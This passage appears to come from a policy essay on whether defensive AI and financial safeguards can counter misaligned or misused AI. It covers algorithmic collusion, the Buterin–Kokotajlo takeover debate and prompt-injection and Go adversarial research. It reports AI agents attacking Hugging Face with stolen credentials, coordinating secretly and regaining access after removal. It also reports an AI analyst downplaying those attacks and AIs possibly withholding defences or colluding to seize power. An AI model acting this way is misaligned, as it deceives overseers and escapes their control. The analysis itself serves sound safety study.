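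The second mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", needs no punishment. Suppose aggressive trading wins 50 half the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 15. An algorithm that loses on its first three tries, which happens one time in eight, may estimate that aggressive trading loses money and stop trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. An algorithm that wins at first keeps trading aggressively, and further results correct any overestimate. Errors that favor caution therefore last longer than errors that favor aggression. If all the traders learn in the same way, they all end up too cautious. This can happen even in efficient markets.

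Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. He has a point about the word, especially for the second mechanism. But other investors lose money with or without an agreement, and the lack of one makes the problem harder for regulators to address.

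It is unclear how often this would happen. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two simulated companies that used algorithms to set prices. The algorithms could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, but only 36 percent of simulations had produced punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other company for one round. The companies were identical and demand was predictable, whereas real markets have more participants and more noise, and people change their algorithms. According to the survey, letting language models communicate as sellers in simulated auctions made them more likely to collude, and instructions about oversight changed their behavior.

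### What central banks fear

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that an advanced trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely. It adds that a model might also learn to manipulate the market or collude without its managers intending or noticing it. When the report was published, trading firms were still experimenting with autonomous strategies and did not have enough good data to train models for unusual conditions.

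In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to study a less deliberate danger. In a crisis, each institution must decide whether to keep its money in place or withdraw it. Withdrawing becomes more attractive as others do it, since the last to leave may lose the most. Human managers may take days to decide, but AI systems with similar data could reach the same conclusion within minutes. They might also calm a market quickly if they all concluded that a shock was harmless. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to become faster and more severe, and they argue that the likelihood of a crisis depends partly on how well the authorities use AI themselves.

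They propose that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms, and set up emergency lending or similar support that starts automatically. This would address the problem of speed, but traders could exploit a fixed trigger. If a central bank always bought bonds after a 10 percent fall, an agent could buy them after a 9 percent fall, push the price down a little further, and sell to the central bank.

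Breeden said in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they reacted similarly to the same events, especially if their objectives had drifted. She suggested considering a circuit breaker or "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. She also said existing rules were not written for autonomous agents and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to check everything these agents do. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, who sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised similar concerns about collusion and volatility in November.

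Researchers have begun to test these fears. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports on simulations of herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The announcement, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), contains no results.

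The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The voluntary practices include human oversight suited to an AI system's level of autonomy, and tests of AI-related cyberattacks. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not develop them to address risks from the most advanced models.

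### What has happened so far

Many financial firms use AI agents, but few give them much freedom. Business Quarter reports that 80 percent of firms in a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used agents to support human decisions. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that fewer than one in ten firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make its own trading decisions. The survey relied on self-reports from about 100 firms.

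Firms already depend on a few suppliers. Three companies accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing arrangements that firms reported. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth. If many firms used agents based on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them at once, and limits on each firm's risk would not prevent that.

The best evidence on how trading halts work against fast traders comes from older algorithms. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within an hour. One investment company had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 without regard to price. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in these futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Even a very short pause can help when buyers exist but their programs have withdrawn, though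 it would help less against an agent that was ready to start selling again.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and the way groups of agents interact. The incidents of 2026 described earlier were attacks on computers. They show that agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not plan, but they don't show what agents would do in a market with financial safeguards.

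### Frozen accounts and liable people

Finance has far more practice than biodefense with opponents who optimize. Fraudsters test banks' controls every day, and highly paid specialists look for trades that satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. Regulators respond by changing rules and adding broad prohibitions, such as the ban on structuring that Hastert broke. The record of human attackers is therefore a better guide to AI agents here than in most other domains, though it comes from people who, unlike AI agents, can go to prison.

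Banks and exchanges can also limit or reverse some damage by freezing accounts, recalling some payments, canceling clearly mistaken trades and suspending traders. Nobody can recall stolen data or a released virus. In 2016 hackers used the payment system of Bangladesh's central bank to request 35 transfers totaling $951 million from its account in New York. Banks stopped 30 of the requests, worth about $850 million, and recovered another $20 million that had reached Sri Lanka. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos that the country's money-laundering law did not cover.

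Regulators can hold a person responsible for what an AI does. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports an earlier speech in which Hall warned that heads of trading would be held responsible for their AI systems. Even if an agent doesn't fear punishment, a manager who could lose a career has a reason to limit the agent's authority and keep a way to stop it. This works only if the manager understands the agent well enough to control it. Once an agent has escaped its owner, punishing the owner comes too late, although banks can refuse to serve any account without a responsible person behind it. Breeden says it is still unsettled who should bear the cost of errors and fraud when consumers' agents make payments.

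### Payments that are hard to reverse

All of these remedies take time. Instant payment systems let an agent move money quickly from account to account. If each transfer takes the agent ten minutes and investigators need two hours to trace each one, the agent will have made 12 transfers by the time they trace the first. They can catch up only if the money stops moving. Delaying suspicious payments solves this better than investigating faster. Since 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay also stops a clever agent, but only if the payment looks suspicious.

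Cryptocurrencies remove several of these safeguards. Any program can create a Bitcoin address without an identity check, and no bank can cancel a confirmed payment. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said less than 4 percent had been frozen and about 28 percent could no longer be traced. In the Bangladesh theft, by contrast, banks stopped or recovered more than 90 percent of the money the hackers requested.

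Some financial safeguards also apply to cryptocurrency. Most transactions are public, the companies behind the largest dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens, and many exchanges check customers' identities before paying out ordinary money. An agent that wanted to buy a building or pay a large staff would probably have to go through one of these exchanges. But an agent that only needed to rent computers or pay a few freelancers could try to avoid banks by finding sellers who accept cryptocurrency directly.

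## Whether AI working for the defender restores the balance

Defenders can use AI too. Mozilla has used it to find flaws in its browser, and Hugging Face used it to notice the break-in of July 2026. If AI gives attackers more speed, numbers and skill, equally good AI for defenders might cancel much of that advantage. In July 2025, Buterin's reply to AI 2027 started a debate about whether defensive AI could work even against a misaligned superintelligence.

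### Buterin's case

Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives its leading AI enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's abilities stay about the same. By 2029, the world in the scenario can cure cancer and aging and upload minds to computers, so he argues that people would also have far better air filters, medical tests and software. He leaves aside whether superintelligence will arrive that soon or be hostile, and asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI.

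Buterin applies the same idea to persuasion. A superintelligence might talk people out of defending themselves, so he wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest, and is only slightly less capable than the persuader. This helper would only have to warn its user about false claims and manipulation, not win a debate, and spotting them may take less skill than producing them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin doubts that everyone could have a good helper in time, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

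Buterin's argument depends on the same three preconditions as his case for biodefense. The first is that physical security is under local control. He thinks this may or may not hold, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir. The second is that the leading AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and here he relies on his prediction about secure software. The third is that no single AI controls what people read and hear, so he welcomes the internet's gradual division into smaller communities.

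All three preconditions require power to be spread out. Buterin thinks it is dangerous to help one well-meaning company or country get far ahead, because nobody could stop its AI if it were misaligned. He wants capable AI widely available and considers hostility to open-source models risky, though he also supports slowing the development of superintelligence. He calls his arguments speculative and says they become stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

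### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, reposted the essay with his objections as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). His main objection is that people may have no loyal AI to defend them. In the scenario's bad ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has aligned its AI. Its main Chinese rival has raced just as hard and made the same mistake, and Kokotajlo imagines that OpenBrain has absorbed or crushed its American competitors. Misaligned AIs then invent the cures for cancer and aging, so the rest of the world gets new technology without controlling it. Any AI helper that people used against the persuader would come from the same misaligned systems.

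This reply requires alignment to fail at every company close to the lead. If one of them succeeded, its AI could check software, design defenses and warn people about the other companies' AIs. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks being able to tell whether an AI is aligned may matter more than being able to build an aligned one at human level. A misaligned AI would then have to keep people from learning how to test its alignment, which Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do.

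Kokotajlo also expects that misaligned AIs could run many impressive defensive projects while quietly leaving out, or doing badly, the ones that could stop a takeover. He compares this to OpenAI, which he says would be investing in better corporate governance if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power. Few people treat the omission as proof of bad intent because there is no strong consensus about what OpenAI should be doing, and the same kind of disagreement could conceal an AI's neglect.

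The researcher Tom Davidson proposed a way to catch an AI that holds back its best ideas for defense. A company could ask its AI and a group of human experts, separately, for the most promising defenses, with the AI listing 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it to stop. This assumes that people can think of the important defenses themselves. Experts already know about air filters and germicidal lamps, so an AI that never recommended them would look suspicious. The test would not reveal that the AI had withheld an idea only a superintelligence could have, or that it had put a subtle fault in a filter design.

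Davidson conceded that a real company probably wouldn't make this effort. Kokotajlo expected some employees to become suspicious, but too few to force a change. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that an AI company has much more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI, so pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but had imagined the company's leaders would trust the AI. By the end, they disagreed more about whether the leaders would be suspicious than about what suspicious people could do.

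They also disagreed about how far behind the defender can safely be. Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack plan if it prepared carefully. But he fears a six-month lead would be too much, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects the extra work of alignment would delay a careful company by more than three months.

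Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine because a takeover and the physical infrastructure to prevent it would both take years. Suppose an attack takes 36 months to prepare once an AI is capable of it. If the defender's AI arrives 6 months later and construction takes another 24 months, the defenses are ready after 30 months, which is in time. If construction takes 36 months, they are 6 months late, unless some of the work began before the AI arrived. An attack that takes only one month and uses existing computers would be over before the defender's AI exists. Davidson's reply therefore holds for an AI that has to build factories or robots first, but not for one that could win by hacking.

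Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that anyone would start building defenses early. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses. His objection assumes that institutions will stay this slow even when AI makes defenses much cheaper to build.

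Finnveden thinks having several rival AIs isn't enough, because if all of them are misaligned, they may cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people and expose the others. People can offer a reward and back it with courts and contracts, whereas an AI plotting to break the law gives its fellow plotters little reason to trust its promises. Finnveden supports offering such deals, but he thinks people would probably offer too little, even if offering a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover. He also expects that very capable AIs could accuse each other in arguments too complicated for people to judge. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argued that people could never verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence.

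Finnveden's argument depends on AIs being able to communicate secretly and agree on how to share what they win. The Hugging Face attack is evidence only for the secret communication. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, so two different models worked together through a channel that nobody had given them. But the agents were all trying to pass a test, and one agent's success took nothing away from the others. Agreeing on how to divide the world's resources would be much harder.

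There was also some confusion about what counts as success. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's defenses could prevent a single, sudden victory, but not that they would win the war that followed, because a country whose power grid withstood every hacking attempt would still have to defeat an army of robots. Finnveden thought a government might avoid this by buying military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo expected the race with China and the AI's own lobbying to stop the government from doing so.

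Four conditions emerge from this exchange. The defender's AI must be loyal, it must be capable enough compared with the attacker's, people must deploy it in time, and it must not fail in the same ways as the attacker's AI or in ways the attacker can predict. Strength in one doesn't make up for a complete failure in another. For example, a very capable AI that works for the attacker makes matters worse. In 2025 the participants had almost no evidence on any of the four, but the incidents and experiments of 2026 provide some.

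### Loyalty

Wijk and colleagues had to investigate the Hugging Face attack with help from an AI whose loyalty was in doubt. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They could not read all this in the time they had, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They write that they cannot rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled them. Reading about other agents' cooperation might have prompted it to collude. They noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed them.

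The investigators did notice that Sol, their AI analyst, sympathized with the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The copy of Sol that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. Neither copy clearly lied, but a security team that relied on such reports could underestimate an attack as badly as if its AI were disloyal.

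Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand, but Sol's reports ran to well over a thousand pages. For some questions, they could use a record that didn't depend on Sol. For example, they tested their reconstructed timeline against the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI had retrieved.

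Despite all this, they consider the investigation a success, and one they could not have carried out in the time available without AI. A defender in their position has to choose between using AI that might be disloyal and knowing very little. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

### Capability, and permission to use it

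Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze its records of the attack, and in hours they did work that would normally take days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The logs contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies the developer as the Chinese company Z.ai.

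The attacking agents were not blocked in this way, since OpenAI had switched off their filters for the test. An attacker who runs an altered open-weight model would not face filters either. A defender's capability therefore depends on what its supplier permits as well as on how good the best model is. The METR investigators ran into the same filters, and OpenAI gave them an unfiltered version of Sol. Few companies could arrange that during a weekend attack, so Hugging Face advises others to choose and test in advance a model they can run themselves. Running it themselves also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

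The case supports Buterin's view that restricting open models can hurt defenders. It also suggests that the defender's model doesn't always have to match the attacker's, since GLM-5.2 was good enough even though the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. But reconstructing an attack from complete logs is easier than stopping one in progress, when the attacker can respond to each of the defender's moves.

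Computing power also affects the balance. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A small hospital might run the same model as its attacker and still fall behind because it could afford far fewer copies.

A law-abiding defender's AI also has to obey the law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face operated from a test environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out. Breaking into the environment to shut it down might have been faster, but American law generally forbids breaking into someone else's computer, even to stop an attack. A rogue agent, by contrast, can use stolen passwords, copy itself to strangers' machines and pay people with stolen money. It may also spend a long time gaining money and influence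 legally, and a defender might have no legal grounds to stop it during that time.

Lawful defenders can ask the police for help, hire people openly, and get data center owners to shut down machines that hacking could not reach. Whether these advantages make up for their slower methods depends on how much damage the attacker can do while the defenders wait for permission. Governments could allow defensive AI to break into attackers' computers, but such an AI would be very dangerous if it was misaligned or if somebody tricked it into attacking the wrong target.

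### Deployment in time

Buterin admits that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. Defenders would therefore have to start on them early, which Yudkowsky doubts they will do.

His pessimism fits some defenses better than others. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) points out that banks already use AI to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds and that email providers use it to catch phishing. Both lose money or customers to such attacks every day. Hugging Face likewise used AI to sort its security alerts before the break-in, because large websites are attacked constantly, but it had not prepared a model for investigating an AI-driven attack. Companies seem to build defenses against attacks they already suffer and neglect those they have only read about, so they would probably be unprepared for a misaligned AI's first serious attack.

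Nouri wants the American government to close this gap by funding AI built specifically for defense, setting standards and testing the results, and giving small utilities, schools and local governments tools they can install without much expertise. A defensive model at a power company, for example, would learn what normal activity on the grid looks like and flag anything unusual before it damaged equipment. This works best against an attacker who has to do something abnormal early on. An agent the power company had installed could behave normally for months, and the defensive model would learn to treat it as normal.

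Someone also has to act on what the AI finds. Better detection would have gained OpenAI little time, because OpenAI did not stop the agents after the alert it received in June.

### Failures that attacker and defender share

Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, argued that even hundreds of competing AI companies might not provide real variety, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Their AIs might then share hidden aims or blind spots. Two cases from 2026 suggest that AI monitors can share an attacker's perspective. Sol adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and the Anthropic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's mistaken belief that the environment was simulated.

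Suppose a bank uses three AI monitors and, because they were trained similarly, the same 2 percent of attacks fool all of them. At least 2 percent of attacks then get through, even if each monitor rarely makes other mistakes, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't lower that share. An attacker that runs on the same model as the monitors can search for attacks that fool them all by practicing on copies of itself.

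Experiments with the board game Go had shown years earlier how much damage a single blind spot can do. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97 percent of their games. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

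The attacker was a poor player that lost to amateurs, and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "we've beaten them ourselves fairly easily". So a defender with a much more capable AI can still lose to a weaker opponent that knows its weakness. AI attackers can have weaknesses too, as the decoys that fooled Claude Opus 4.8 showed, so people might be able to exploit blind spots in a superhuman attacker.

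Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat such programs. Separate teams built KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but all three programs learned mainly by playing against themselves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the technique by studying the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

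Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three ways to remove the weakness.

| Defense | Result against the old attack | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training | Never lost to the original attacker | A retrained version of that attacker won up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving | Usually beat all the earlier attackers | A new attacker won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
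| A new program with a different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker | A retrained attacker won 78% of games |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human beginner can easily learn to avoid. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn about the mistakes they share.

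The defenses did make attacks require more resources. The new attacker that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, though another attacker still won 42 percent against a much deeper search. Protecting the program against any one known attack also took few resources, but each repair gave little protection against other attacks. A real defender might do better than these programs, which stayed fixed while the attackers trained against them.

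OpenAI has since tried a similar contest with language models on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that another AI will read. This matters for defense because an AI that monitors a network has to read whatever the attacker writes. GPT-Red earned rewards for hijacking other models, and those models earned them for resisting and finishing their tasks. It found more successful attacks than human testers did. It also got an AI that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

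OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one test on scenarios not used in training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4 percent of the time, a lower rate than against any earlier model tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks in a 2025 collection. On other sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, it resisted between just over half and 89 percent of attacks, though errors in the tests account for some of the failures. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". An attacker who can try repeatedly would succeed more than 4 percent of the time.

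This result is better than those of the Go defenses, but the tests were not equally hard. The attackers that beat the Go programs had trained against the finished defense, whereas GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. A closer comparison would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how quickly its success rate rises.

When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, the attacks it found against one model often failed against the others. A defender who uses several different models therefore gets some protection, especially if the attacker doesn't know which ones. But one style of attack worked reliably on a wide range of models.

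OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so the attacker and the defender come from the same model family and may share weaknesses that pitting them against each other would not reveal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed. For the bank with three similar monitors, a fourth language model would probably add less protection than a fixed payment limit or a call to the customer on a known number. An agent can get around those too, but it would need a different method from the one that worked on the monitors.

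## What a defense is worth if it cannot hold indefinitely

An attacker that keeps adapting, like the programs trained to beat the Go program KataGo, may eventually get past almost any defense. The defense can still give defenders time, reveal the attack, discourage the attacker, or leave people able to rebuild. The value of these benefits depends on how the defenders use them and on the attacker's goals.

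### Delay

When a company builds an AI model with a dangerous new ability, others can usually build an equally capable one later for much less money. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match that performance for a tenth of the cost.

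In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before such an ability reaches criminals and terrorists an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for new attacks, stockpile protective equipment, and plan how to recover. Toner supports modest delays in releasing the best models openly, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because they let defenders start earlier.

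Suppose a new generation of models appears every six months and attackers get each one a year later. Defenders need nine months to prepare for each generation and can work on only one at a time. They finish preparing for the first generation three months early and for the second just in time, but they are three months late for the third and six months late for the fourth. If every generation were kept from attackers for another six months, the defenders would first be late for the fifth generation instead of the third. If the defenders instead cut their preparation time to six months, they would never fall behind.

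The buffer exists only if the defender gets the model before the attacker does. Toner says her argument doesn't cover the risk of losing control of AI, where she is much less hopeful about adaptation. A misaligned model is already running at its developer before anyone else has access to it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so restricting public access to that model would have given Hugging Face no extra time.

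### Warning

Suppose a company's monitoring detects 90 percent of serious attacks, but its staff respond in time to only 30 percent of the alerts. The company then stops 27 percent of these attacks. Improving detection to 99 percent would raise this to about 30 percent, while responding in time to 60 percent of alerts would double it to 54 percent.

In June 2026, OpenAI received an alert but let the test continue. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes critics who asked why the company had not stopped the tests and paused training after discovering the agents' message board, and why it had limited the outside investigators to the attack on Hugging Face. Studying the agents' earlier movements through OpenAI's own network might have helped other companies recognize such an attack sooner. OpenAI says it is centralizing and strengthening its incident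 response.

Whole societies can also be slow to respond. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures to reduce smoking came decades after people widely understood its dangers. They warn that adaptation to AI could stall because people don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the capacity to act, or countries fail to coordinate.

A company can respond faster if it decides in advance which alerts will stop a system and who has the authority to stop it. That decision is fairly easy for a test, which can run again later, but much harder for a system that a hospital depends on.

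Warning also requires the attacker to do something visible while there is still time to respond, which a strategically adaptive agent would try to avoid. As agents become more capable, a year without alerts becomes weaker evidence that they are safe.

### Deterrence

Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would be a "strong deterrent" to an AI that already holds a powerful position.

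Suppose such an AI values complete victory at 100 and its present position at 60, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If a failed attack would still leave it with 20, attacking is worthwhile when 100p + 20(1 − p) > 60, where p is its chance of winning, so any chance above 50 percent is enough. An AI that values its present position at only 5, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it, would attack with a 10 percent chance of winning even if failure would leave it with nothing.

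Buterin's argument therefore assumes an AI that has a lot to lose and cares about its own future. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so the prospect of individual failure did not discourage them.

Military strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attack harder, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation. Denial can discourage even an agent that has little to fear from punishment, but only if the agent loses something when an attempt fails, such as computing power or the chance to try again later.

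An AI that holds back from attacking may only be waiting for better odds. If it expects its chance of winning to grow from 40 to 70 percent in two years, the defense has gained only those two years. If the AI instead expects defenses to improve, it may have a reason to attack before they do.

Kokotajlo agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027. But he thinks the situation would already be grim once a deceptive superintelligence had the trust of its developer and the American government. It would be a better strategist than its opponents and would also start from a stronger position, so its chance of winning might be too high for deterrence to work.

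### Recovery

The ability to recover is most valuable when harmful incidents are frequent but limited. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that AI agents will cause some accidents in complicated systems whatever precautions people take. A country that limits the damage could eventually gain more from AI than the country that developed it first. Jackson expects resilience to become more important as incidents grow more severe and spread more easily. However, he analyzes only futures between great abundance and catastrophe, so he assumes that someone is left to recover.

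Recovery also requires removing the attacker. Suppose a hospital needs three days to rebuild its computers after an intrusion. If the next intrusion comes 300 days after the rebuild, the computers are down about 1 percent of the time, but if the same agent gets back in after two days, they are down 60 percent of the time. The agents at OpenAI took just under two days to get back onto the internet after the company rebuilt its package store.

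The hospital therefore has to find and close the agent's way in, replace stolen passwords, and get someone to shut the agent down. If nobody can find the computers the agent is running on, the hospital may have to rebuild its systems repeatedly. Rebuilding also can't reverse the death of a patient who died while the computers were down.

### Restricting access to the strongest models

Because these benefits are uncertain, governments might want to control the companies that build the most capable AI instead of relying on everyone else's defenses. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises *AI as Normal Technology* but asks what happens if it is wrong. An AI that improved itself could rapidly develop abilities that strain economies, laws and governments. If AI is abnormal in this way, Thompson can understand extraordinary regulations that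 stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting access is "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. Governments have had some success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Developers around the world know the core techniques, and rival states can match the best models within months. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, and one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo them.

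To gain more time, governments would have to license models, limit open-weight releases, and control who can use commercial models. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would keep growing. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking.

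They accept some controls. They consider limits on chip exports a modest intervention, and they think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that resilience is harder to organize than restrictions, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone against a few companies. This is a serious problem for their own proposal, because a government that can't organize better defenses would waste the months it gains from a restriction, but it also couldn't follow their advice to invest in resilience instead.

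Their reply is mainly about people who misuse AI, and limiting who can use a model is different from regulating how its developer trains and tests it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies during tests. A rule requiring developers to isolate such tests and be ready to stop them would have addressed those incidents directly, and it would not depend on keeping the model secret. It would not stop a developer that ignored the rule or worked in a country without one.

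### Policies that help in one future and hurt in another

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four categories.

| Category | Examples | If AI could become superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labor markets | Still helpful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government | Still helpful |
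| Preparing for particular harms | Early warning systems, AI tools for defenders, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and its regulation more widely | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make the AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the policies in the last row could help unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence. They call this tension "inescapable" because people would have to centralize control of AI to contain a superintelligence but decentralize it to protect themselves from each other. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a change of course would affect only later models.

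Suppose an open release brings a benefit of 1 if AI remains a normal technology and causes damage of 10 if it helps a superintelligence escape control. The release is worthwhile only if the probability of the bad outcome is below about 9 percent. If the damage is 1,000, the probability must be below about 0.1 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. An open release doesn't clearly pass this test, since it could do enormous harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence. They answer that restrictions carry risks too. If most of the economy relied on one or two permitted models, an attacker who found a flaw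 in one could exploit it everywhere that model was used, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

### Armored sheep and hunted wolves

Many critics would rather ensure that the strongest AI systems are safe in the first place. Kokotajlo thinks the best strategy is to keep the most powerful AIs aligned at all times, and that it may be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned. Abram Demski adds that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people had thought of. Defenders who prepared for engineered viruses and hacking might have prepared for the wrong attack.

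The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within about a decade, and thinks the resulting models would make arguments about what AI can't do "moot". In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. Both sides accept that self-improving AI could change which strategy is right, but disagree about how likely such a discontinuity is.

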